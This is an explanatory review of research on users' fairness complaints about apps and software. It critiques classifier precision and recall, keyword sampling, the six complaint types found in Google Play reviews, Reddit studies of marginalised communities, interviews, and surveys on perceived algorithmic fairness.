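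Every review in this set contains a keyword, so many of the rejected ones come close to being fairness complaints. The team rejected "I don't think it's fair" because the user doesn't say what is unfair. It also rejected a review from someone who lost access to personal data when their drive was suspended over a copyright claim. Yet it accepted the review from the user whose account kept getting restricted every 24 hours. The two reviews differ only slightly, in that the second user called the restrictions unfair and denied having done anything to deserve them, while the first only described what had happened.

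### Training the classifiers

The team tested ten classifiers, which are programs that label each review as a fairness review or not. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, gives each feature of the text a weight and turns the weighted total into a probability. The features were short sequences of letters and lists of numbers that represent the meaning of words and sentences. The team trained BERT and RoBERTa, language models with 110 and 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers), further on the labelled reviews. It gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, no extra training and asked it to answer yes or no to whether a text related to a fairness concern.

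For every model except GPT-3, the team used ten-fold cross-validation. It split the labelled reviews into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. Performance is usually measured as the average over the ten rounds.

RoBERTa had the highest F1 score, 0.82, and BERT had 0.80. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that falls sharply if either is low. GPT-3 had the highest recall, 81%, but its precision was only 63%, giving it an F1 of about 0.71. A program that flagged every review in the labelled set would have an F1 of about 0.61, because 43% of them are complaints.

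A support vector machine, another traditional method, had the highest accuracy, at 83%. Two people reading the same review agreed only slightly more often, on 84% of the reviews in the first round and 87% in the second. A model can't do much better on this question, because the labels depend on who read the review.

The team chose logistic regression to label the full collection. It averaged 85% precision and 70% recall. Of all the models, it had the highest precision and the highest AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen fairness review above a randomly chosen non-fairness review.

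The paper's abstract gives the precision as 94%, but that figure comes from only the seventh of the ten rounds. Each round tested only about 260 reviews, so the scores vary by chance, and a single good round overstates how well the model will do on new reviews. The average across the ten rounds, 85%, is a fairer estimate, and a later check of flagged reviews found a precision of 88.75%.

### How many complaints the model missed

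The model flagged 91,974 of the 9,475,506 reviews, or 0.97%. Complaints make up 43% of the labelled set but are rare in the full collection, so a model's scores on the labelled set can be a poor guide to its performance on the full collection.

Logistic regression was more precise on the full collection than its error rate on the labelled set would suggest. In the labelled set, it wrongly flagged about 140 of the 1,473 reviews that weren't fairness complaints, or 9.5%. At that rate, it would have wrongly flagged roughly 890,000 reviews in the full collection. If 1% of all reviews were complaints, it would have found about 66,000 real ones, so its precision would have been 7%. The most likely reason it did better is that the non-complaints in the labelled set were unusually hard to classify. All of them contained a keyword, whereas a typical review says that the app is great or that it crashes.

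Recall seems to have suffered instead. To check the model, the team labelled 400 reviews it had flagged and 400 it had not, and reported a precision of 88.75% and a recall of 95.17%. The precision means that 355 of the 400 flagged reviews were real complaints. The recall then implies that 18 of the 400 unflagged reviews were complaints too, since 355 ÷ (355 + 18) is 95.17%.

That recall is correct for those 800 reviews, but the model had flagged half of them. In the full collection it flagged fewer than one in a hundred. Each flagged review in the check therefore stands for about 230 reviews, while each unflagged one stands for about 23,500. Scaling up both halves gives:

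Complaints found: 88.75% × 91,974 ≈ 82,000

Complaints missed: 18/400 × 9,383,532 ≈ 422,000

Recall: 82,000 ÷ (82,000 + 422,000) ≈ 16%

If the 400 unflagged reviews are representative of all the unflagged ones, the model missed about five complaints for every one it found. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 18 complaints. Given sampling error alone, the model could have missed anywhere from about 270,000 to 660,000 complaints, which would put its recall between about 11% and 23%.

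A bigger uncertainty is where those 400 reviews came from. The paper describes them as drawn from 91,974 non-fairness reviews, but 91,974 is the number of reviews that the model flagged as *fairness* reviews. Perhaps the team drew the 400 from a random subset of the unflagged reviews, equal in size to the flagged set, in which case the calculation holds. If it drew them from unflagged reviews where complaints were more common, such as those containing a keyword, the sample overstates how many complaints the model missed, and the true recall is higher than 16%.

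The estimated total number of complaints depends heavily on recall. The table applies three possible values of recall to the same 82,000 real complaints.

| Recall | Where the figure comes from | Missed complaints | All complaints | Complaints expected in 400 random unflagged reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | The check, taken at face value | 4,000 | 86,000 | 0.2 |
| 70% | Average in cross-validation | 35,000 | 117,000 | 1.5 |
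| 16% | The check, scaled up | 422,000 | 504,000 | 18 |

The last column shows why the reported recall can't apply to the whole collection. If the model had found 95% of all complaints, a random sample of 400 unflagged reviews would usually contain none, but this one contained 18. Even at 70% recall, such a sample would contain only one or two on average.

Rezaei Nasab and colleagues say that fairness reviews make up roughly 1% of all reviews, which would favour the first two rows, but this figure isn't independent evidence because it is close to the share the model flagged and probably comes from it. Tjikhoeri and colleagues' sample is independent, but only one of its 50 reviews raised an ethical concern of any kind, not just fairness, and a sample that small is consistent with almost any share from well under 1% to about 10%. A new random sample of 400 unflagged reviews, with a clear account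 of how it was drawn, would distinguish the third row from the other two.

### Precision for finding types, recall for counting

The team preferred precision because it planned to sort the flagged reviews into types, and it ended up with six. Irrelevant reviews would have made the groups less distinct, and the sorting required enough complaints of each kind rather than every complaint. Logistic regression was therefore a sensible choice, even though RoBERTa had the better F1.

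Someone who wants to know how common complaints are, or whether they have become more common since an update, needs a good estimate of recall. High recall helps, but low recall is manageable if it is known and stable, because dividing the number of real complaints found by the recall gives the total. Here the recall could be 16% or 70%, so with 82,000 complaints found, the total could be 504,000 or 117,000.

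For a company that wants to catch serious cases, missing a complaint about racist bans may be far worse than having an employee read an irrelevant review. On the labelled set, logistic regression missed about 340 complaints and raised about 140 false alarms, while GPT-3 missed about 215 and raised about 540. GPT-3 is therefore the better choice if a missed complaint is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm. That threshold would be higher in the full collection, which contains far more irrelevant reviews that could be flagged by mistake.

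Accuracy is the wrong measure for any of these purposes. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) shows why, using language models that screen scientific papers for literature reviews. Only 172 of the 4,496 papers in one collection were relevant. Gemma 7B rejected all of them and was still 96% accurate, while Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of them and was 92% accurate. Llama does better on a weighted error score that counts a missed paper as ten times as bad as a false alarm, with 1,181 to Gemma's 1,720 (lower is better). Similarly, if 1% of app reviews were fairness complaints, a program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

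### What keyword sampling hides

Sorathiya and Ginde found that most studies of ethical concerns in app reviews use keywords to find the relevant reviews. The method is efficient. Tjikhoeri and colleagues raised the share of reviews with an ethical concern from 2% to 30% by adding keywords over nine trial rounds, ending with 109. But reviews found this way are weak evidence of how common any concern is.

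Of the 787 TikTok reviews they labelled, 95.9% raised an ethical concern, the highest share of the ten apps. They had first drawn 200 keyword matches from each app. They then searched again for rarer concerns, including discrimination, using separate keywords for each and without balancing the apps, which brought TikTok's total to 787. The 95.9% therefore partly reflects how well the keywords worked, and doesn't mean that nearly every TikTok review raises an ethical concern.

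Keyword sampling also inflates classifiers' scores. BERT did best of the models that Tjikhoeri and colleagues tried, with an F1 of 0.94 on these filtered reviews. But 62% of the reviews raised a fairness concern, so a program that flagged every review would have scored 0.76. The test doesn't show how BERT would do on unfiltered reviews, where the researchers had found a concern in one of 50.

A classifier trained on keyword matches can also flag reviews that contain none of the keywords. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues' classifier flagged 91,974 reviews, but only 46,700 reviews in the whole collection contained any of the 21 keywords, so at least 45,000 of the flagged reviews contained none. One read "why does iOS have a dark mode, and Android doesn't?" Another read "Where is the Arabic language? All languages except Arabic." Neither user mentions fairness, but both compare how the app treats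 different people, and the model detected that.

Even so, every complaint the model learned from contained a keyword, so it is probably best at finding complaints that resemble those. This may be why it missed so many, and it means the missed complaints may be of different kinds from the ones it found. Someone who calmly reports that a face filter doesn't work on their skin might use much the same words as someone reporting a bug. If such reviews are rarely flagged, even careful sorting of the flagged reviews will not reveal them as a type.

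### Language models instead of keywords

GPT-3's low precision is a poor guide to what current language models can do, because Rezaei Nasab and colleagues used text-davinci-003, which is several generations old. They also didn't give the model the definition that the human coders had, and only asked whether a text was "related to a fairness concern". A text like "I don't think it's fair" arguably is, so some of GPT-3's false alarms may have been reasonable answers to the question it was given.

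Researchers can also search without keywords by using natural language inference, in which a model estimates whether one statement follows from another. The researcher writes a hypothesis, such as "the user is complaining that the app treats some people worse than others", and the model scores how strongly each review supports it. The dark-mode review could score highly without containing any particular word. In Sorathiya and Ginde's survey, only one of the 37 studies had selected its reviews this way, and it was about privacy. In *CMER*, Sorathiya and Ginde (2025) had already combined natural language inference with a large language model to find privacy and security reviews among more than 382,000 reviews of investment apps. Fairness complaints may be harder to find, since users express them in more varied ways and even trained coders disagree about them.

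In *Crossing Margins*, Olson, Humbert and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead of keywords to identify ethical concerns. They collected 36,777 Reddit posts that mentioned any of 50 popular apps, from forums for people who belong to at least two marginalised groups, such as Black women. The model labelled each post with a concern from a list that included discrimination, or with "none". Of these posts, 6,906 (19%) explicitly raised an ethical concern.

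The researchers first used GPT-4 to label the social media posts, in August 2023. One of them then read ten posts from each category and kept the categories in which at least eight of the ten labels were right. Most of the scores they list are nine or ten out of ten. Addiction got only six, partly because GPT-4 had applied the label to someone who craved attention from a partner who was scrolling TikTok. They list no score for discrimination. Ten posts is a small sample, so a score of nine out of ten is compatible with a true precision as low as about 56%. The check also doesn't measure recall, because the researcher read only the posts that GPT-4 had put in a category, not the ones it had missed.

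In March 2026 they extended the labelling to all 36,777 posts. GPT-4 would have cost too much, so they tried smaller models. GPT-4o mini was about 50% accurate and cost under $5. GPT-4.1 nano reached about 56% after fine-tuning, which is extra training on examples of the task. GPT-4.1 mini, also fine-tuned, reached 76.12% and cost about $20 to $30.

These are the newest accuracy figures for labelling concerns of this kind, but GPT-4, not people, labelled the fine-tuning examples in 2023. The 76% therefore mostly measures how often one model agrees with another, and the smaller model may have learned GPT-4's mistakes. The 76% also can't be compared directly with the 83% from app reviews, because choosing among a dozen labels is harder than answering yes or no. Each post got only one label, so a post about racist bullying might be counted as cyberbullying and left out of the discrimination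 total.

The low cost may matter more than the accuracy. If labelling all 36,777 posts cost $20 to $30, labelling all 9.5 million app reviews at the same price per text would cost roughly $5,000 to $8,000. The actual cost should be lower because app reviews are shorter than Reddit posts. A researcher could then skip the keyword search and have a model label every review.

A model run on every review must very rarely flag ordinary ones by mistake, though. Suppose 1% of the 9.5 million reviews are complaints and the model finds all of them. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 100 of the others, it will raise about 94,000 false alarms alongside 95,000 real complaints, and its precision will be about 50%. To reach 90%, it could wrongly flag only about 1 in 900. A second, slower pass over the flagged reviews could remove many of the false alarms, but it couldn't recover complaints the first pass missed.

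Error rates can also differ between groups of users. Olson and colleagues use their labels to compare how often different communities raise each concern. If the model detects discrimination less often when people describe it in one community's slang than in another's, the comparison will be wrong even if the average accuracy is good. The remedy is to have people label a random sample of posts from each community, including posts the model marked "none", and calculate recall for each community.

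## What users complain about, and how it depends on who is asked

The largest group of fairness complaints in the Google Play Store comes from Android owners who object that iPhone owners get a better app, which has nothing to do with race, sex or any other protected characteristic. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues found this by sorting the 91,974 reviews that their classifier had flagged. Researchers who read Reddit or interviewed people found different complaints, because they heard from different people and counted different things as complaints.

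### Six types of complaint in app reviews

| Type | Reviews | Share of flagged reviews | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal features across devices | 18,090 | 20% | A Samsung owner can't get an update that already works on years-old iPhones |
| Treatment of users' own content | 10,368 | 11% | A creator with 38,000 followers gets fewer than 200 views |
| Gender and race | 9,715 | 11% | A user asks whether an app is only for girls, since all its filters are |
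| Political censorship and promotion | 8,774 | 10% | A user accuses an app of manipulating its algorithms to promote political correctness |
| Advertising and subscriptions | 7,418 | 8% | A paying subscriber can skip only a couple of times |
| Missing languages | 4,850 | 5% | A user asks for Urdu because many people can't read anything else |
| None of the six | 32,759 | 36% | |

Device complaints rank first partly because the reviews came from Google Play. That store serves Android phones, so hardly any reviewers were writing as iPhone owners. If an app works better on Android, its iPhone users will complain in Apple's store. The 18,090 reviews show that Android owners resent getting the worse version of an app, but they don't show how often either group gets it.

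A few of these complaints may be about something else. One Android owner said their camera had more megapixels than an iPhone's, yet the app made their videos look pixelated. Another wanted the dark mode that iPhones had and said the light mode hurt their eyes. If that second user has an eye condition, the complaint is partly about disability, which the law does protect.

Complaints about users' own content come mainly from social and video apps, where people can count their views and likes. One video editor wrote that their views, comments and subscribers kept disappearing, while their editor friends had all passed 10,000 views on at least one video. This is more evidence than most users have, but it is still weak because views also depend on the videos. Users with these complaints compared themselves with friends or famous creators. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues note that developers would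 struggle to identify such groups in advance.

The reviews about gender and race describe different problems. One user complained that an app had only girls' filters, which is a design choice. Another called an app "very racist" because it wouldn't let them choose their sexuality or meet people from their own country, so the fault may lie in a sign-up form and a location setting. A third said an app had banned them because of how they looked, which would be a decision by a moderator or an automatic check. An engineer who received all three under the heading "gender and race" would have to investigate each separately.

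Most complaints about political bias came from people who thought an app was suppressing their views. Some also objected to losing advertising income from their videos. People who complained about advertising and subscriptions often didn't compare their treatment with anyone else's. For example, the subscriber who could skip only a couple of times thought the company had broken a promise, which seems more like a matter for consumer law than discrimination law.

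Complaints about missing languages form the smallest type, with 4,850 reviews. The team had already thrown out every review that wasn't in English, so these came only from people who could complain in English about the lack of another language. Complaints about gender, race and missing languages together make up about a quarter of the reviews that the team assigned to a type.

### How the team made the types

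The team first turned each review into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, so that reviews about similar things lie close together. It then sorted the reviews into groups using k-means. In this method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k, and the program places k centres among the reviews. The program assigns every review to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its reviews, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The result depends on where the centres start, so the team ran the program 100 times for each k and kept the tightest grouping.

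The team tried every number of groups from 2 to 10. Ten scored best on a measure designed for reviews that raise several topics at once, but it was also the highest number they tried, so a larger one might have scored better. They stopped at ten because the labelling work suggested there were no more than ten dominant concerns, and they accept that more groups might have revealed rarer ones.

Next, the team measured how well each review fitted its group, using the silhouette score, which is high when a review is much closer to its own group than to any other. They dropped two of the ten groups because more than 60% of their reviews scored below average. For each of the other eight, one researcher read the 30 reviews with the highest scores and suggested a topic. Three colleagues checked the reviews and the topics. The team then merged overlapping topics, which left six.

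So the names of the six types rest on 240 reviews, about one in 400 of those flagged, chosen as the most typical in each group. Reading the most typical reviews shows what a group is mostly about but can miss its other topics. If 1,000 of the 9,715 reviews under gender and race were really about age, the 30 most typical could easily include none of them. The team's definition of a fairness review names age, but neither age nor disability is one of the six types.

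Subtracting the counts for the six types from the total leaves 32,759 reviews with no type. Rezaei Nasab and colleagues put the two groups they dropped at around 18,090 reviews, but this is exactly their count for device complaints, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. On either estimate, at least a fifth of the flagged reviews have no type, and these could include another type as large as any of the six.

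K-means also puts each review in a single group, although some users complain about several things. One premium subscriber objected to the number of advertisements, the lack of support for creators and the app's recommendations in one review, which was counted in only one group. The counts would be easier to interpret if someone read a random sample from every group, including the two loose ones, and recorded every complaint in each review.

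### Which apps attract the most complaints

Communication apps had the highest rate of flagged reviews (1.76%), followed by social apps (1.64%) and entertainment apps (1.45%). Finance apps had 0.39% and business apps 0.16%. This is nearly the reverse of what one would expect from the research literature, much of which concerns loans and jobs.

Some of the difference is probably real. Social apps show people how others are doing, through views, likes and followers, so their users have something to compare, unlike users of an invoicing app. The kind of complaint also varies. In the two role-playing games, 607 of the 669 complaints that fit a type were about advertising and subscriptions.

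The size of the difference is much less certain, because the classifier's mistakes matter more where complaints are rare. About 11% of the flagged reviews were false alarms, or roughly one per 900 reviews across the whole collection. Missed complaints could matter even more, since 18 of the 400 unflagged reviews the team checked were complaints. The table shows how four categories change if the false alarms, and then also the missed complaints, are spread evenly over all apps.

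| Category | Flagged | Without false alarms | Without false alarms, with missed complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 1.76% | 1.65% | 6.1% |
| Social | 1.64% | 1.53% | 6.0% |
| Finance | 0.39% | 0.29% | 4.8% |
| Business | 0.16% | 0.05% | 4.5% |

Communication apps have 11 times the rate of business apps in the first column, about 30 times in the second, and only 1.3 times in the third. An even spread is unlikely, and the 400 unflagged reviews may not have been a fair sample. But the table shows that the ranking could come largely from how well the classifier recognises complaints about different kinds of apps. About 70% of its training examples came from the 40 apps with at least 45 keyword matches each, so they may have included few complaints about banks.

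The categories are also small. Finance and business have four apps each, and seven of the 23 categories have only one, so a single badly run app could skew the results for a whole category.

Finance is more prominent in a study of inclusiveness by Nowshin Nawar Arony and colleagues, which used posts from Twitter and Reddit as well as Google Play. According to HackerNoon's *inclusiveness concerns in different types of apps*, fairness was the most common of six kinds of concern, appearing in 355 of 1,211 posts, and was especially common for social media, financial and e-commerce apps. Financial apps had 212 posts about inclusiveness of any kind and business apps had 71. These counts also depend on how many posts the researchers collected about each kind of app. As in the Google Play figures, social media attracted the most complaints and business software very few.

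### The same complaint under different labels

Researchers who start from ethics in general, rather than from fairness, sort complaints differently. Tjikhoeri and colleagues used 16 labels, one of which is discrimination. That label covers discrimination by an app, its services or its community of users, and also cases where users get fewer functions because of where they live. Censorship, accessibility and cyberbullying have separate labels. The table compares where some typical complaints would go under the two schemes, judging by the definitions.

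| Complaint | Rezaei Nasab and colleagues | Tjikhoeri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A feature is missing in the user's country | Fairness review | Discrimination |
| The app removes political posts from one side | Fairness review, under political censorship | Censorship |
| Other users send racist abuse | Not a fairness review, unless the user blames the app or its owner | Discrimination or cyberbullying |
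| A blind user can't operate the app | Fairness review, but no matching type | Accessibility |
| The Android version lacks dark mode | Fairness review, under unequal features | Probably no label |

Two research teams could therefore read the same reviews and disagree about how common discrimination is. Tjikhoeri and colleagues report that censorship, identity theft and safety came up most often in the user reviews they studied of ten popular apps. Discrimination isn't on that list, but most of what the Google Play team called political bias would have counted as censorship in their study.

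Identity theft and safety may also rank high more because keywords find them easily than because people raise them often. The second keyword search, for the rarer concerns, covered everything except privacy and censorship, so it added reviews about both identity theft and safety.

Two of their other findings are harder to explain by the choice of keywords. Reviews that raised an ethical concern had lower star ratings and received more votes from other users. Other people seem to recognise these complaints, although a vote may only mean that the reader dislikes the app too.

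How complaints are labeled matters most when one user mistreats another. Olson and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tushev, Ebrahimi and Mahmoud of discrimination in the sharing economy, which includes services such as ride-hailing and home rental that connect users with one another. If a host turns down guests because of their race, the company hasn't rejected anybody, and its software may be working as designed, but the guests will probably still complain about the app. A scheme that covers only unequal treatment by the app or its owner may miss these complaints, while one that also covers the community will catch them. It would then be up to the company to find out whether it could have prevented the discrimination, for instance by hiding guests' photos until the host accepts.

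### What marginalised communities say to each other

App reviews are addressed to a company, while Reddit users mostly write to one another, in forums called subreddits. In *Along the Margins*, Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman (2023) used Reddit because it allows posts of up to 40,000 characters and throwaway accounts. They found 586 subreddits for seven groups: people of particular races, women, LGBTQ people, people with physical disabilities, neurodivergent people, people who are homeless or nearly so, and people from the Global South (poorer countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America).

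The researchers collected 459,523 posts in November 2021, of which 23,533 named one of 12 large social platforms. From each group of subreddits, they chose the five that mentioned platforms most, 35 in all, and labelled 2,201 posts from them. About 26.5% of the labelled posts raised an ethical concern. Discrimination was the most common, at 25.9% of the concerns, and censorship made up 24.4%. Cyberbullying (9.5%) and addictive design (7.6%) were much less common.

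This figure is far higher than the one for app reviews, but the two measure different things. The labellers assumed that users were right and that platforms were responsible for whatever happened on them. In one post, a user who had lost a pregnancy resented seeing other people announce theirs on Facebook. The labellers counted this as an ethical concern, although the user didn't accuse Facebook of anything. They also struggled to label posts consistently. Their agreement was only 0.38 in the first trial round, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 1 in the final round, which had 14 posts, and one researcher then labelled the rest alone.

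Most of the complaints about race were about other users. Subreddits about race supplied 79 of the discrimination complaints, or 57%. Of these, 53 concerned racism by white users towards Asian or Black users, and the others concerned conflicts between or within marginalised groups. Some users blamed the platforms, usually for failing to condemn racism against Asian people. A company that looked for discrimination in its ranking model would find little to explain these posts, because users are complaining about what the company lets other users do.

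Censorship ranks high because 106 of the 135 censorship complaints (79%) were about one man, a moderator of the subreddit r/Feminism. Users said he removed their posts and banned them for writing about ordinary feminist issues. Moderators are volunteers, so this was a dispute with another user who held some power. Most of the complaints date from 2012 to 2015.

These complaints probably entered the sample because of how the researchers chose subreddits. They counted Reddit itself as a platform and preferred subreddits that mentioned platforms often, so they included r/WhereAreTheFeminists, where people discussed the moderator at length. Without those 106 complaints, only 29 about censorship would remain, fewer than for cyberbullying or addictive design, and discrimination would rise to about 32% of all concerns. The same dispute explains why women's subreddits had the highest rate of concerns,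 which appeared in 55% of their posts that named a platform.

Subreddits for physically disabled people had the lowest rate, 9.7%. Many users there valued the contact with others that social platforms gave them. But the researchers looked only at posts about social platforms, and two of the five subreddits were for people with sciatica and prostatitis. We can't tell from the low rate whether, say, a banking app works with a screen reader, which reads the screen aloud to blind users.

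Some of the Reddit complaints don't match any of the six types from Google Play. Women on LinkedIn reported messages that opened with "Mr.". Several people searched Pinterest for clothes on women who weren't white and got only white women. Users in the Global South who looked for information on politics and personal finance found information about the United States. These are representational harms, or close to it, since the software left people out or assumed they were someone else. They may be scarce in app reviews because the app is working normally, and a user who gets American tax advice may not think to mention it in a review.

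In a later study, Olson and colleagues focused on people who belong to at least two marginalised groups. The law professor Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term "intersectionality" in 1989 to describe how overlapping forms of disadvantage create problems of their own. Black women, for instance, may face discrimination that neither white women nor Black men do. Olson and colleagues cite facial analysis software whose error rates were 20 to 35% higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. A study that reports only separate averages for women and for Black people could understate such a gap.

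The later study's subreddits covered 33 combinations of groups, and a language model judged that 19% of the 36,777 posts raised an ethical concern. The figure for people with one marginalised identity was 26.5%, but this doesn't show that people with several complain less. The later study covered 50 apps, including many that aren't social platforms, and its labelling was stricter because it counted only explicit concerns.

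The subreddits are also spread very unevenly across the combinations. Of about 745 subreddits, 338 were for LGBTQ women, while four combinations, including people of colour on low incomes, had only one each. The researchers took at most 1,000 posts from each subreddit, which limits how much a single large forum can dominate but doesn't make up for the shortage of posts from groups with almost no forums.

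### What people mention in interviews

Interviews can include people who would not have written a review or post about their concerns. *What is unethical about software?* (2025) reports interviews with 19 people in the Netherlands, only four of whom worked in IT. The interviewers first let people talk about whatever worried them in the software they used, then asked specifically about addiction, censorship and discrimination.

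Sixteen of the 19 interviewees raised privacy unprompted, and seven raised transparency. Discrimination rarely came up until the interviewers asked about it. Twelve people then said it concerned them, but nine of those first needed an example of what discrimination by software might be.

| Concern | Expressed it when asked | Of these, needed an example |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction | 11 | 1 |
| Censorship | 13 | 7 |
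| Discrimination | 12 | 9 |

About the same number of people expressed each concern, but the number who needed an example varied widely, probably because some problems are easier to see than others. People watch themselves and their friends scroll for hours, so nobody has to explain addiction to them. They also see what looks like evidence of privacy violations. Nine people mentioned targeted advertising, and one described texting a friend about a raincoat and then seeing an ad for one on Instagram. An ad like that feels like proof of surveillance, whether or not it is. People seldom see similar signs of discrimination on their own phones.

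The interviewers gave the example of an automated system that screened job applicants in a biased way, and the researchers acknowledge that this shaped the answers. People condemned the system, and two were appalled that anyone had thought of building it. Two others thought that employers were continuing an old habit with software. Because these opinions concern a case that the interviewer described, they reveal little about whether these people had experienced discrimination themselves or would recognise it if they did.

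Two of the people who needed no example used "discrimination" in a different sense, to mean telling people apart. They objected to apps that do this to choose what each person sees. One worried that an app would use traits such as race and age to infer what she wanted, then show her an entirely different view of the world from someone else's. By this definition, an app discriminates whenever it personalises anything. A researcher who found her complaint by searching for the word could easily misread it.

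The opposite happens as well. The same woman said that friends who posted in support of Palestinians had seen their view counts fall from 500 to 60, and she suspected that the platform was hiding their posts. In the Google Play study this would be a fairness complaint about political bias, but she gave it as an example of censorship.

Seven of the 19 had stopped using an app because of an ethical concern. Three cited addiction, three privacy and one transparency. Nobody mentioned discrimination. A group this small is weak evidence about how many people leave for that reason, and the 12 out of 19 who expressed concern when asked can't be used to estimate concern in the Dutch population either. The contrast between the two halves of the interview is more reliable, because the people were the same and only the question changed.

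Answers may also depend on where people live. *Where Do Users Draw the Line?* (Kieft, Duits and Guzmán, 2025) found that people from the Global North and the Global South differ significantly in how they would respond to an ethical problem in software. If people in one region tend to quit an app and people in another tend to complain, reviews will overstate the problems in the second region.

### Who is missing

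A problem reaches these collections only if someone notices it, writes about it where researchers look, and uses words that the researchers' method can detect. Two made-up cases show how this can distort the counts. In the first, an app has no dark mode for its 500,000 Android users. Half of them know that iPhone users have one, 2% of those write a review, and a classifier detects 70% of the reviews, which gives 3,500 complaints. In the second, an identity check wrongly rejects 20,000 people because of their skin colour. Only 5% of them suspect the reason, and the other rates are the same, which gives 14 complaints. The missing dark mode affects 25 times as many people but produces 250 times as many complaints, even though being wrongly rejected is a much worse problem.

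People who give feedback on software aren't typical of its users. Olson and colleagues cite research showing that men give more feedback than women and that most people who give it are aged 35 to 44. Studying Reddit doesn't correct for this, since most of its users are white American men. Choosing subreddits for marginalised communities only partly helps. Several of the 35 subreddits in the 2023 study were for men, such as those on Asian masculinity and men's mental health, and the researchers think that choosing the busiest forums may have favoured them.

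The app-review study and the Reddit study, *Along the Margins*, used only English texts, which excludes many more people. *Along the Margins* calls this a crucial weakness because it aimed to capture feedback from marginalised people. The obvious remedy is to collect reviews in several languages and have native speakers label some of them. Translating English keywords would probably not be enough, because people may complain about unfairness without using their language's word for "unfair".

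The app-review study's other filters had similar effects. Its four-word minimum would exclude a review that said only "racist app". Its minimum of 10,000 reviews per app was sensible for a study that needed a lot of text, but an app built for deaf people or speakers of a small language may never get that many.

Users of chatbots and image generators are largely missing too. *Along the Margins* uses posts collected a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the posts about people with several marginalised identities stop in June 2023. In the Dutch interviews, one person wanted ChatGPT to give its sources and another worried about AI-generated pornography, but the six types of complaint from Google Play include nothing specific to generated text or images. A user who gets a stereotyped story from a chatbot can also ask for another one, so the complaint may appear only in the conversation,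 which the company can read but outside researchers usually can't.

Finally, app reviews can miss people who never become users. Google Play accepts reviews only from people who have installed the app, which leaves out anyone whose phone is too old to run it. Someone who can't read any of an app's languages may give up on the first screen. A tenant rejected by a landlord's screening software has no app to review and may not know the software exists. To find these people, researchers would have to start with those who applied for something, or might have, and ask what happened.

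## What people call fair in surveys and experiments

Some people never write a review or post, so researchers have to ask them what they consider fair, and the answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In one experiment, about four people in five judged algorithms by whether each group got the same results. In another, participants thought it fairer to keep a ten-point gap in accuracy between two races than to close it.

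### Four ways of asking

| Design | What participants do | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview or workshop | Discuss examples at length | Concerns the researchers hadn't thought of, and the reasons for them | Few people, and the examples steer the discussion |
| Rating a described decision | Score how fair it is, or how fair one part of it is | Which features go with a judgement of unfairness | Participants usually have nothing at stake |
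| Choosing between two algorithms | Pick the fairer or the more discriminatory one | Which fairness definition best fits their choices | Only the definitions on offer can win |
| Random assignment | Judge the same case after reading different information | Whether the information changed the judgement | It tests only the wording that the researchers wrote |

Many studies combine these designs. Only random assignment can show what caused a difference in opinion, because the groups otherwise differ by chance alone. None of the four designs shows how people would behave if a real lender turned them down, although one experiment came close by deceiving its participants.

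### Workshops with people likely to be affected

For *A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), Woodruff, Fox and colleagues held five workshops of five hours each with 44 adults in the San Francisco Bay Area. Two workshops were for people with low incomes and little formal education. The other three were for Black women, for Black and mixed-race men and women, and for Hispanic or Latino people. The researchers later interviewed 11 participants individually.

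Each workshop discussed three cases. In one, a newspaper's website showed a man advertisements for high-paying jobs and a woman advertisements for low-wage ones. In another, a search engine suggested phrases that portrayed Black men and boys as criminals. In the third, a restaurant app left out businesses in high-crime neighbourhoods.

Most participants had never heard of algorithmic discrimination, but they had often faced discrimination in daily life, such as being stopped by police or followed by shop staff. The cases made many of them angry, especially the search suggestions. One woman worried that her son would look up a Black teenager's name and see the word "thug" beside it.

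Small statistical gaps between groups bothered participants much less, and they mostly regarded these gaps as natural imperfections that nobody could fix. Woodruff and colleagues point out that small gaps can add up to a large disadvantage over time. Participants' views of fairness differ from the formal definitions, most of which measure exactly such gaps and can't account for a demeaning search suggestion.

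Participants blamed programmers, whom they assumed to be mostly privileged white men, as well as prejudiced internet users and the news media. They rarely mentioned unrepresentative training data, a common explanation among engineers.

Google employed three of the four researchers, the workshops took place at a Google site, and participants knew that the company was involved. All three cases concerned what people see on a screen, which may be partly why stereotypes seemed more important than error rates. The researchers said "algorithmic discrimination" instead of "algorithmic fairness" because, in their experience, "fairness" could make people think narrowly of equality. People may therefore answer survey questions about fairness differently from questions about discrimination.

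### Which information a decision may use

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues asked 576 Americans about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They recruited 196 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and 380 from a survey company's panel chosen to resemble the population. Participants read that judges in Broward County, Florida, used a program to help decide who gets bail. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair it was to use each of ten kinds of information that COMPAS collects.

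The Mechanical Turk workers agreed about only two of the ten. About 95% thought it fair to use the current charges, and 94% the defendant's own criminal record. More than half thought it unfair to use each of five others:

| Information used | Unfair | Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Education and behaviour at school | 71% | 21% |
| Social life and free time | 70% | 23% |
| Criminal records of family and friends | 67% | 26% |
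| Safety of the neighbourhood | 64% | 30% |
| Attitudes to crime | 51% | 40% |

Participants also rated eight properties of each kind of information. They judged whether it was reliable, relevant and private, whether a person could choose to change it, and whether it could cause someone to break the terms of their bail. They also judged whether using it could create a vicious cycle or harm a legally protected group, and whether membership of such a group could cause the information.

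A simple model used a person's eight ratings to predict whether that person would call the information fair to use. It was right 88% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers and 87% of the time for the panel. Always guessing "fair" would have been right about 57% of the time for the Mechanical Turk workers.

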